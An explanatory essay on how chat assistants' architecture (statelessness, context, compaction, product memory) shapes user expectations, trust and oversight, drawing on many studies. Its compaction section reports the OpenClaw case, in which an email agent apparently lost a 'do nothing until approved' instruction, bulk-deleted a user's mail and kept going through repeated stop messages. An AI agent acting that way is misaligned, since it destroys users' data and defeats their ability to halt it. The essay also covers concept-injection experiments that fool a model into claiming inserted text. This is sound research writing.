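# How the Architecture of AI Systems Shapes User Expectations, Trust and Human Oversight

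## How a chat assistant is assembled and what users assume about it

A chat assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a computer program that replies in ordinary language to what a person types or says. At its core is a large language model, a mathematical function that developers have fitted to an enormous body of text so that it can continue any text it receives. People using these programs rely largely on habits they formed with other people, and some of those habits don't suit an assistant. Which habits are unsuitable depends on how developers train the model, what software they wrap around it and how they deploy it. Unsuitable habits affect how much people trust an assistant's output and whether they can catch and correct its mistakes.

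A user spends an afternoon drafting a quarterly report with an assistant. A week later she opens a new conversation and types, "Redo the report as we discussed." A colleague would know what to do. She assumes that last week's discussion still exists and that the assistant can draw on it. She also assumes that its abilities go together as a person's would, so that if it can draft a decent report, it can also add up the columns. Finally, she expects it to be trying to help and to tell her if it has lost track of the discussion. These assumptions are reasonable, and with some products they are sometimes all correct, but for reasons that have little in common with why they would be correct about a colleague.

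### From request to reply

Developers train the model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large corpus. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts to reduce a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Its average over the corpus is called the cross-entropy.

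During post-training, developers continue adjusting the same weights using example conversations, human preferences between replies, and tasks with checkable answers. This turns a text-continuing program into an assistant. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) warns against picturing post-training as a removable filter over a neutral core, because it changes the weights that encode the model's knowledge and skills. Once training ends, ordinary use does not alter the weights.

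Before the model receives the user's six words, the product's software assembles a context, which is all the text the model will receive for this reply. The context begins with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, usually invisible to the user, in which the company sets the assistant's role, tone and limits. The software adds the conversation so far, any documents the user has attached and, in some products, notes stored from earlier conversations. All of this must fit within the context window, the most text the model can take in at once. If the product has stored nothing about last week, the context contains only the system prompt and the user's six words, with no record of the discussion they refer to.

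The model then computes a probability for every token that could come next, and a decoding rule picks one. Suppose the reply so far is "Sales in the third quarter", and the model gives 0.5 to "rose", 0.3 to "fell" and 0.2 to "stalled". A rule that always picks the most likely token writes "rose" every time, while one that samples in proportion to the probabilities writes "fell" about 30% of the time. A setting called temperature changes these probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 squares each one and rescales them to sum to 1, which lowers the chance of "fell" to about 24%. The software appends the chosen token and the model computes again, so the choice of verb affects the rest of the reply. The user sees only one of many possible replies.

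The software treats some output as a command and doesn't show it on the screen. The model may produce a request to search the web, open a file or run a calculation. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. A model in a loop like this, where its outputs take effect as actions, is an agent. Filters may also check text entering or leaving the model, and block or replace it. Finally, an interface presents the result, typically as a chat message that uses the word "I".

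Users can rarely tell which part of this chain produced what they see. Lin gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. In the company's own app, the assistant refuses questions about the 1989 Tiananmen protests or answers with the party line. Some of this behaviour comes from the weights, and some comes from filters on the company's servers that interrupt or overwrite replies. Because the weights were public, outside groups could retrain or edit them, and they reported versions that answered the suppressed questions and kept most of the model's other abilities. When a company keeps its weights private, outsiders cannot distinguish the model's behaviour from the filter's.

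Engineers often use "architecture" to mean only the layout of the neural network. Questions about users need a wider definition that includes the trained model, the product around it and the deployment, meaning who runs the system, for whom, and within what work routine. Two medical trials that Lin cites show how much the routine can matter. In the first, from 2024, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians with conventional resources, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. A later trial used the same cases and scoring, but had the clinician and the AI each make an independent assessment before the AI produced a synthesis of both. Clinicians' accuracy reached 82–85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. Lin attributes the improvement to the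 redesigned workflow.

### Four distinctions, and the folk theories that blur them

Lin argues that much confusion about language models comes from conflating things that are separate along the path a request takes, and proposes four distinctions.

Pre-training teaches a language model to predict the next token, but that objective alone does not determine what the deployed system can do. GeneGPT, which connects a language model to online genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genetics benchmark, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Each answer is also only one sample from the distribution a model has learned, so a user who gets a bland answer, probably under cautious default settings, cannot conclude from it that the model can only produce the average of the internet.

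Memory in a chat assistant can mean three things. The weights hold a lossy compression of the training text. The context holds the current conversation and anything else the software adds, for as long as it fits. The product may also keep profiles, logs and documents outside the model and add parts of them to the context.

Lin also distinguishes task competence from agency, meaning beliefs, desires and intentions of the system's own. A considerate reply is evidence that the system can write considerate replies, but only weak evidence of any intention behind them. This distinction is the most open to dispute. Lin states flatly that current systems lack human-like understanding and consciousness, yet concedes at the end that the framework cannot settle whether they genuinely understand or have agency. Either way, it makes sense for users to find out which tasks the system does reliably and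 to treat its inner life as a separate question.

In the quarterly report example, the user misses two of these distinctions at once. Suppose that last week she attached a spreadsheet and the assistant quoted her sales figures correctly. She concludes that it knows them. This week she asks for the figures again without attaching the file, and the assistant returns a table in which several numbers are wrong. She had credited the model alone with a result that depended on both the model and the file, and she had mistaken information in the context for information in the weights. Her expectation would have been reasonable for a colleague who had read the spreadsheet. Lin recommends asking where the information is stored in the product and how the product reuses it, rather than whether the model remembers it.

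Such expectations rest on what Lin calls folk theories, the intuitive and often half-stated explanations that people, including experts, use to make sense of a technology and decide how to act toward it. Several began as part of careful arguments. "Stochastic parrots" was shorthand in a 2021 critique of the scale, data sources and harms of language models, and "a blurry JPEG of the web" was the writer Ted Chiang's comparison with image compression. These phrases became folk theories when people took them out of those arguments and used them as complete accounts of what the systems are. Folk theories range from the view that the systems are trivial to the view that they are developing minds.

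Lin's paper makes its argument without data of its own, but polling suggests that the confusion is real. The blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reports a poll that asked what an AI system is doing when it responds to a prompt. Only 28% of respondents chose the correct answer, that it guesses the next words from learned patterns. Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% that it follows a prewritten script, and 6% that a person in the background writes each reply. Regular users did no better, with 27% correct. The question is slightly unfair, since an assistant with a search tool does look things up before the model writes. Still, people who think the exact answer comes from a database have little reason to check whether the system made it up.

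### Mental models, trust and reliance

A folk theory can cover anything about a technology, including its makers' goals. A mental model is narrower. It is a person's working idea of how a system functions, and it guides what they ask of the system and when they check it. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) points out that a mental model need not describe the system's internals, as long as it captures the behaviour that matters to the user. According to the review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a good mental model lets the user interpret the system, predict its behaviour and know its limits.

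By that standard, many people's mental models of chat assistants are patchy. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), participants of varied technical backgrounds admitted that they did not really know how an assistant's stored memory works. Participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) read human-like intent into a chatbot's behaviour while recognising that it runs on statistics.

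People's mental models of a chatbot affect how they interpret its failures. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites a finding by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro that people with a computing background or long experience with language models treat a nonsensical reply as an error and carry on, whereas novices think the model acted of its own accord and find the reply uncanny. Repeated failures may not correct a bad mental model. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) describes users who fit contrary evidence into their existing mental models when it should make them reconsider the tool's reliability. People can also trust a service without having a detailed picture of it. In the 21 interviews of *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025), people had a simpler and more consistent picture of stand-alone services such as ChatGPT than of Google's Gemini with its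 surrounding products, and they trusted the stand-alone services more.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the act of using the agent's output. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, while a user with ten minutes to a deadline may paste in a paragraph she does not trust. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a measurement of reliance.

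Overreliance means relying on a system more than its reliability warrants. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) apply the term both to accepting a wrong output and to delegating a task that a person should have kept, and they stress that overreliance is usually unintentional. They trace it to the model (fluent, confident wording), the product (no signal of uncertainty) and the user (too little time or expertise).

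Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can actually do. Lee and See add that trust can be more or less specific. A user of a chat assistant might reasonably trust its grammar and distrust its arithmetic, so a single level of trust would be wrong for one of them. They describe too little trust in some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and risked losing the benefits of automation, and too much on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its crew did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

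Human oversight is people's ability to notice what a system is doing, judge it, and stop or correct it in time. The *Royal Majesty* shows that a crew at the controls can still fail to notice. Americans say they want oversight of AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026, in which fewer than one in ten would let AI decide, without human supervision, who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or who goes first for medical treatment. But they may not be well prepared to supervise it. Some 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, yet when respondents judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they averaged 48% correct. The sample came from an online panel with quotas, not random selection, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Even so, daily users were far more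 confident, with 82% saying they understood the basics, but scored almost the same, averaging 49% correct.

### Machines, tools or companions

Expectations also come from what people hear about these systems. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an experiment on 470 US adults who had no background in computing and said they knew little about AI. In November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or to no video. The videos had the same narrator, introduction and explanation of how models learn from data. One presented language models as machines and explained next-word prediction. Another presented them as tools, with typical uses and tips for writing requests. The third presented them as companions and compared talking to one with talking to a close friend who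 cares about you.

Participants then rated language models on 40 mental capacities, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). Chen and colleagues used statistical analysis to group capacities whose ratings were correlated.

| Capacities | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive (e.g. remembering, reasoning) | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional (e.g. having intentions, free will) | 2.15 | 1.62 |
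| Physiological (e.g. feeling tired) | 1.14 | 1.12 |

One short video raised the ratings for memory and intention, two capacities that the user with the quarterly report took for granted. The shift was modest, and even the companion group rated emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale. The instructions invited participants to draw on what they had just learned from the video, so some may have just repeated what they had heard. However, the effect remained when Chen and colleagues removed the five capacities that the companion video had mentioned.

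The companion group saw more of a mind in the system than the tool group did, but rated their trust in its output lower, at 4.31 out of 7 compared with 4.77.

A follow-up in August 2025, with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities, found the same effect on beliefs about language models and added a test of behaviour. Participants answered eight difficult two-option questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to travel from mouth to stomach, after being given written answers from a fictitious system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong and half contradicted themselves, with every combination of the two included. Chen and colleagues measured reliance as the share of cases in which a participant's answer matched Theta's. Overall reliance was about 75% and barely differed between groups, ranging from 74% after the tool video to 77% after the companion video.

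The machine video did reduce agreement with answers that contradicted themselves. Across all participants, agreement with Theta fell from 85% for consistent answers to 62% for inconsistent ones. Among those who had watched the machine video, it fell from 87% to 57%. Whether an answer was correct had no reliable effect on agreement, which is unsurprising because Chen and colleagues had picked questions few people could answer unaided. Participants could catch an error that was visible in the text itself, and knowing something about the mechanism seems to have helped.

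Experience with a system may also change beliefs about it, though the evidence for this is weaker. In the companion group, participants who rated cognitive capacities after working with Theta's answers gave them 5.41, compared with 5.83 from those who rated them beforehand. The tool group showed a similar drop, but the difference was not reliable across all groups combined. Ratings of cognitive capacities also fell from 5.58 to 5.22 between the two studies, and Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because people had nine more months to become familiar with the technology.

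## Statelessness: each reply is computed from the text supplied

The request "Redo the report as we discussed" fails when the context holds no record of last week's discussion. An assistant depends on supplied text just as much within a single conversation, though this is harder to notice. When the user sends a tenth message, the product sends the first nine to the model again with it. The assistant therefore seems to follow along as a person would, even though the model has not been keeping track of the earlier messages.

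Let θ stand for the model's weights, s for the product's standing instructions, x₁, x₂, … for the user's messages and y₁, y₂, … for the assistant's replies. The model draws reply number t from the distribution

p_θ(y | s, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, x_{t−1}, y_{t−1}, x_t).

Anything else in the context counts as part of this text. The weights θ are the same at every turn, and the formula has no term for anything the model retained from producing the earlier replies. The model is called stateless because whatever makes the tenth turn different from the first is in the text to the right of the bar. Some services keep the transcript on their own servers, so an app sends only the newest message, but the model still receives the whole conversation.

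Without caching, resending the whole conversation with every request would waste computation. If each exchange adds 500 tokens, the twentieth request carries about 10,000 tokens, and the model would process 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 105,000 tokens over all twenty requests. Providers avoid most of this work by storing the intermediate numbers that the model computes for each token and uses when processing later ones. These numbers depend only on the weights and the text up to that point, so the server can reuse them and process only the new tokens, about 10,000 in all. If the server deletes the cache, it can recompute everything in it from the transcript. The next reply then takes longer, but its probabilities stay the same apart from rounding.

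Statelessness is separate from the size of the context window, though people often confuse the two. Windows have grown very large. *CypherTurn*, a 2026 benchmark for database queries, lists Claude Opus 4.7 with a window of a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. A larger window lets a conversation run longer before any text has to be dropped, but the next conversation includes that text only if the software supplies it. Models also don't use everything in the window equally well. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a technical report from a company that sells retrieval software, tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks.

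Statelessness is also different from the absence of learning. A company could retrain its model every month on logged conversations, and each request to the new model would still be stateless. An engineer could also build a network that has a state but doesn't learn, by keeping its internal activity running from one request to the next while its weights stay fixed. The difference matters for privacy, because a user who hears that the model "remembers nothing" may conclude that nobody keeps what she types. Lin counts this as a misconception about memory, since the operator may log conversations and train on them.

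### The edited transcript

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to launch a product in May or September, and it recommends May. Someone with access to the stored conversation changes the reply to recommend September, then asks, "Why did you say that?" The model will probably answer that September leaves more time for testing and that customers will be back from their holidays. Those may be good reasons to launch in September, but the reply recommends September only because someone edited it.

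The model's explanation depends only on the weights and the context. The edited transcript is identical, token for token, to one in which the model really had recommended September, so the model gives each possible explanation the same probability in both cases. In the edited case, the explanation cannot describe a decision by the model, which never recommended September. The same procedure produces the explanation in the genuine case, so it must be a reconstruction from the transcript, whoever wrote the reply.

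Something close to this experiment happens in ordinary use when a user switches models partway through a conversation. The second model receives the first model's replies labeled as the assistant's, and will generate text defending them in the first person.

A model's explanation of an earlier reply can be a reconstruction and still rest on the internal states that produced the reply, much as an engineer can rerun a calculation to find out why it gave a certain result. To answer "why did you say that?", the model processes the whole transcript, which recomputes the states that preceded the original reply (or the server fetches them from the cache). The original recommendation depended on the model's weights, the text and a random draw. If the model is the same and the context is unedited, the states that made May a more likely answer than September are available again in full. Only the draw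 is lost, along with any working text that the product has since removed.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests whether Claude models, made by Lindsey's employer Anthropic, use internal states computed earlier in a conversation. In one experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as the model's reply, a technique developers call a prefill. In the next turn, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word as an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, but added a pattern of numbers representing the concept of bread to the model's internal activity at a point before the inserted reply. This time the model accepted the word as intended. The visible text was the same both times, so the model's answer must have depended partly on internal states computed before the reply.

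This shows that an explanation can draw on more than the text of the transcript. It also shows a way to fool the model, since a false internal state made it claim a word it had not chosen. In a related experiment, Lindsey told the model that he might inject a concept into its activity and asked whether it noticed one. Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best settings, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey calls this capacity "highly unreliable" and warns that models often add details about their supposed experience that nobody can verify.

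G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a fainter signal that is present even when no one asks the model a question. They measured entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero when a model gives one token all the probability and rises as the probabilities spread out. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three tokens give an entropy of 1.03 nats. Five models answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then processed all five sets of answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own text than on any other model's. The difference was 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with around 70 billion weights and close to zero in models with 2 billion. A model that had only been pre-trained showed no such difference.

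Models in the study could also report an insertion when asked. But G. and Lindsey traced these reports to a different mechanism, which is active only just before the model answers a question about tampering. The models do not seem to continuously track who wrote the text in a way that an ordinary user could check.

The wording of the question matters too. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a prompt that warns the model that someone may have tampered with its earlier text, then asks it to answer "me" or "not me". A user who types "why did you say that?" gives no such warning. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) adds that models lean towards "yes" when asked whether they detected something. It also describes earlier tests in which models detected altered reasoning at modest rates. The benchmark instead changes the model's answer and records whether the model reacts without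 being asked.

The objection is therefore partly right. A model can sometimes tell that it was unlikely to have written a reply, but it cannot detect an inserted reply that it was likely to write. If the model gave "September" a probability of 0.4, it would have written that recommendation itself in four runs out of ten, and its internal states contain no record of whether it did so in this one. Being able to recognize inserted text also doesn't mean that a model can explain its own. Even a model that correctly identified "bread" as inserted every time might give poor reasons for a recommendation it had made.

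### What users expect to carry over

Some users assume that an assistant can report why it produced something. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) call this "native explainability" in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*. One of them had watched a developer ask a model why it suggested a piece of code, confident that the answer would faithfully describe the model's reasoning. A developer satisfied by such an explanation may then skip running the code.

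To find out which mistaken expectations users have in practice, O'Brien and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Contributors shared their chats in exchange for free use of a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The chatbot could not access the web, run code or draw on earlier conversations, so a request that assumed it could do any of these was a possible sign of a misconception.

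The researchers randomly selected 500 English-language conversations containing Python code, then excluded 92 that turned out not to be in English or not about Python. At least two researchers agreed on a possible misconception in 50 of the remaining 408. The most common, with 20 cases, was that the chatbot could access the web. One user gave the chatbot a link to a dataset of images and asked for a program to detect fractures in them. The chatbot wrote one without any information about how the dataset was organised. Another 14 users made requests that would require running the program, such as removing every error from it.

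Users referred to an earlier session in only four conversations, and only one of those references was clear. In that one, the user asked the chatbot to take "the previous programming problem you solved" and round the answers to dollars and cents. This suggests that people rarely ask outright for something from a past conversation, but it doesn't show that they understand how the system works. A belief appears in a log only when a user acts on it, and a user who wrongly thinks the assistant knows her project may never mention the project.

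The counts are also uncertain. When three other researchers labelled a sample of the flagged conversations, their agreement with the original labels was between 0.43 and 0.50, on a scale where O'Brien and colleagues treat 0.8 as strong. Much of the disagreement was over intent, since a user who writes "remove all errors" may have a false belief about the tool or may just be asking hopefully.

Many assistants do have such features, so each of these expectations is correct for some products. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that a chatbot's interface should state which commonly assumed features the chatbot lacks, rather than leaving users to learn this from its replies, which may be false.

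An assistant may promise future work, writing, for example, "I'll work on this and get back to you on Friday." But once the reply is complete, the model stops computing for that conversation until another request arrives. One of the researchers described a user whose assistant had said a task would take several weeks, and who came back weeks later to ask how it was going. The estimate was a plausible continuation of the conversation, as it would have been from a contractor, but no process had been working on the task.

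For a model's promise to mean anything, the software has to act on it. For "I'll get back to you on Friday", it must schedule a job that sends the model a new request that day. For "I'll remember that", it must save a note and add it to later contexts. Without a saved note, "I'll remember that" still has some effect within the conversation, because the model computes later replies from text that includes both the promise and the fact it refers to. Similarly, if a user asks to go back to an earlier version of her program and the product hasn't saved one, the model must reproduce the old code from the transcript, and it can introduce changes as it does so.

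### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Even when all the relevant text is in the context, its arrangement can change the result. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took tasks that models do well when given the whole instruction at once, and split the instructions across several messages. One is a school arithmetic problem about Jay, who wants 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour but loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in later messages.

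The experiment tested 15 models on about 600 instructions across six kinds of task, including writing Python functions, querying databases and summarising documents. Another language model simulated the user, revealing at most one piece of the instruction per turn. Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each format, producing more than 200,000 simulated conversations. In a control condition, the model received all the pieces in a single message as a bulleted list.

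Every model scored lower on every task when the instruction arrived in pieces, on average 39% lower than with the original wording. GPT-4.1's score fell from 93 to 46 out of 100 on database queries and from 92 to 71 on arithmetic. Models given the bulleted list kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The scoring even favoured the split version, because a model could answer at every turn and received credit for its best answer.

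Laban and colleagues then measured the loss of ability separately from the loss of consistency. For each instruction, they took the 90th percentile of the model's ten scores as its aptitude, or what it can do on a good run, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles as its unreliability. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. For GPT-4.1, the good-run score fell from 82 to 71, while the bad-run score fell from 68 to 24. A user whose first attempt goes well could therefore judge accurately what the model can do but badly overestimate how often it does it.

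Much of the problem comes from answering too early. After the first message about Jay, a model may assume a rate and a target and work out a solution. That guess becomes part of the context. As more details arrive, the model tends to patch its old solution when it should start again, and it confuses its own assumptions with what the user asked for. Models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. Performance dropped about as much for o3 and DeepSeek-R1, the two models that write out long reasoning before answering, as it did for the others. Their replies were longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

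Simple remedies helped only a little. Laban and colleagues report in the 2026 conference version of their paper that telling the model to expect an incomplete, multi-turn request improved performance by about 1%. Repeating all earlier parts of the request at every turn recovered 15–20% of the loss. With temperature set to zero, which should remove nearly all the randomness, the gap between good and bad runs was still around 30 points. They advise users to ask the assistant to gather everything said so far into one instruction, then paste that into a new conversation. This works because the model is stateless and the new context contains the requirements without the failed attempts.

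The size of the effect in real use is uncertain. Laban and colleagues call their experiment a stress test and think it understates the problem, because real users change their minds and leave things out. The experiment might also overstate the problem, since a real user who saw a premature answer could say that she hadn't finished. All the tasks were in English and had answers that a program could score, so the results provide little evidence about tasks such as helping with a short story.

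Later models do better, but the problem remains. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes a retest by Laban's team in which the average drop was 33%, down from 39%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test based on real patients' medical questions, found that GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. Follow-up questions may be harder, so this is weaker evidence than Laban's, where the task stayed the same. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) extended the comparison to questions that require combining several facts. Letting the models look up documents raised their scores but didn't close the gap. Llama-3.3-70B beat a Gemma model by 5.1 points when the question came all at once, but only matched it when the question came in pieces.

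Researchers disagree about why models get lost in multi-turn conversations. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models haven't lost any ability but misread what the user intends. The best support for a view like this comes from training. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports training models to wait for the full request, then answer as if it had come in a single message. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, rose from 44.7% to 71.7% on split instructions. It was just as stateless after this training, so statelessness can't be what makes models get lost. Statelessness does mean that an early wrong guess stays in the text and influences every later reply, unless the model has learned to discount it or someone removes it.

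### Compaction and the OpenClaw inbox

Removing text from the context also carries risks. When a long conversation, or an agent's run through many files, approaches the limit of the context window, the software has to drop something. A common method is compaction, in which a model summarises the older part of the context. The software then builds a new context from the standing instructions, the summary and the most recent messages. The model computes later replies from the summary instead of the original text, so details the summary omits no longer influence them.

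Standing restrictions are especially easy to lose when software compacts a long context into a summary. "Don't delete anything until I approve it" may be a single sentence followed by thousands of lines of email, and a summary written to keep the task moving will focus on the goal, the progress and the next steps. The context may also be summarized many times. If each summary had an independent 95% chance of keeping the restriction, the restriction would have only about a 60% chance of surviving ten summaries. This routine editing of the transcript may leave no sign that anything is missing.

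Compaction can sometimes help, because a shorter context can be easier for a model to use. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested how well personal assistants that handle both text and images find evidence from earlier in a conversation, before and after compaction. Two small Qwen models got much worse as the conversation grew, then partly recovered after compaction. A larger Qwen model kept getting worse, while GPT-5 stayed nearly stable. These results concern finding evidence, and a model that can still find a fact after compaction may have lost an instruction not to do something.

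A widely reported case from February 2026 seems to show an AI agent losing a prohibition its user had given it. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands on a user's computer and work through their email. According to her account, reproduced on Willison's blog about AI tools (Willison, 2026), she had told the agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. She wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction".

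The agent began deleting email in bulk. Yue was following on her phone and asked at 6:00 pm what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, then to stop again in capitals, but it kept issuing commands. One command included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She finally ran to the computer to shut the agent down.

Yue's posts and a screenshot of the exchange support the outline of the case well, but some details are unsettled. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), a machine-written entry in a public monitor, reports that hundreds of emails were deleted, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails. Press explanations such as The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* repeat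 the compaction account, which comes from Yue, and she wasn't certain of the whole story. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's configuration files, and thought she might have missed one.

If her account is right, the summary kept the goal of clearing the inbox but dropped the condition attached to it. Her earlier success with the small inbox didn't show how the agent would behave without her instruction in the context, because that inbox never triggered compaction. The trust she had formed was reasonable for the test but too high for her real inbox, and she could not have seen the difference in the agent's replies.

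Compaction doesn't explain why Yue's stop messages failed, because she sent them after the deletions had begun. A typed "stop" is also just text, so it works only if the software adds it to the context before the model produces its next command and the model then follows it. Her posts don't establish which of these steps failed. Ending the program finally worked because it didn't depend on the model following an instruction.

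An instruction changes the probabilities of what the model writes next for as long as it stays in the context. Even then, small failure rates add up over many steps. A model with a 99.9% chance of following a restriction at each step would have only about a 61% chance of completing 500 steps without a violation, assuming the steps were independent. Developers can keep standing restrictions in the context by having the software copy them in word for word after every compaction, but the model may still violate them.

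A limit in the software applies whatever the context contains. If the agent's login for the mail server allows reading but not deleting, the server will reject a delete command. But someone has to configure such limits correctly, an agent that can run commands on a computer may find another login there, and an agent with fewer permissions can do less. Requiring the software to get a person's approval before each deletion keeps the agent more useful, but it interrupts that person, perhaps too often for her to read each request properly. In Yue's case, read-only access would have been enough, because she had asked only for suggestions, and for those the agent needed only to read her email and write a list.

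## Memory added by the product

A company can make a stateless model appear to remember by storing information outside the model and adding some of it to later contexts. In the formula for a reply, this product memory is one more piece of text, m, to the right of the bar:

p_θ(y | s, m, x₁, y₁, …, x_{t−1}, y_{t−1}, x_t).

The model stays stateless. What the user experiences as memory depends on what the software stored earlier and how much of it the software included in the model's input this time.

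Suppose the user with the quarterly report asks an assistant in March to rearrange her week, and mentions that she is getting divorced and has to see a lawyer on Tuesday. In May a supplier sends its figures late, so she asks the assistant to draft an email to her manager requesting two more days for the report. The assistant gives "a difficult period at home" as the reason, although she has not mentioned her home in the May conversation. If she skims the draft and sends it, her manager learns something she had not decided to tell him.

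### How the divorce reaches the email

The simplest kind of product memory is a list of saved notes. If a user mentions a divorce in March, the model writes a command, separate from its reply, and the software stores a sentence such as "User is getting divorced". The software then adds the whole list to the context of every new conversation. When the user asks in May for an email requesting more time because a supplier is late, the model also receives the note about the divorce. It might mention the divorce in the email, because people often give trouble at home as a reason for needing more time.

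Another product might search her old chats instead of storing a note. The software turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the new request and compares that list, a, with each passage's list, b, using cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The March chat might score well because it also concerned deadlines and a crowded week, and the divorce would then enter the context as part of the passage. Engineers call this process of looking up text and giving it to the model before it writes retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

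A product can also keep a profile of the user, which a background process updates by reading many chats and rewriting a summary such as "Finance manager, prefers short emails, going through a divorce". Each rewrite can drop outdated details, but a sentence in the summary may combine several chats and match none of them exactly. Agents often keep their own files too. An agent that manages the user's calendar could write "keep Tuesdays free, divorce lawyer" in a notes file and read it at the start of every later job. The user can open that file if she knows it exists.

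ChatGPT now combines several of these methods. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, it can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files in her library and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on her plan and region. It doesn't search her history for every reply. With what OpenAI calls improved memory, ChatGPT continually updates a broad summary, though some users can switch back to the older list of separate entries. ChatGPT may also use remembered details to word a web search.

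A post by OpenAI lists three stages of the system: saved memories in 2024, saved memories plus an early version of a background process called "dreaming" in 2025, and a third version of dreaming in 2026. The technology site Thurrott reports that the latest version began reaching paying users in the US in June 2026.

Claude and Gemini also carry information between conversations. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that ChatGPT may extract memories at every turn, whereas Claude may do so at the end of a session. It adds that system prompts extracted from such products suggest that the software typically inserts a fixed set of statements about the user when a conversation starts. The paper's sources for Claude and Gemini are company announcements from 2025 and 2024, so the details may have changed, as ChatGPT's have.

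### What users think memory is

Few users understand these mechanisms. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* interviewed 18 Chinese users aged 19 to 27, most of them well educated, with questions centred on ChatGPT. Their ideas about memory fell into four groups.

Some users thought of memory as a buffer that lasts for one conversation, so they opened a new chat to clear out a flawed instruction. This works if the product has no memory or the user has switched it off, but with memory on, the instruction may come back in the new chat. The researchers also see a privacy risk, because people who think a chat disappears when they close it have little reason to leave out private details such as a divorce.

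Others thought their conversations became part of the model's training data, and one worried that the company was using his data for training from the very beginning. Memory does not work this way, since a saved note stays outside the model's weights and goes only into that user's contexts. The privacy worry is more reasonable, because OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". That setting is separate from the memory controls, so switching off memory does not keep a user's chats out of training.

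A third view was that the system actively processes what people type. One participant described a model that analyses the conversation and stores the points it needs in a separate memory, which is close to how saved notes work. People who think this way can see the use of telling an assistant to remember something, but they may also worry about what it infers. One participant was sure ChatGPT could work out his profession from his questions, and another compared such inference to "running naked". The researchers suggest that this feeling could lead people to censor themselves.

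The remaining participants, including an AI researcher, could not give a clear account. Another participant had switched the feature on but never opened the page for managing it.

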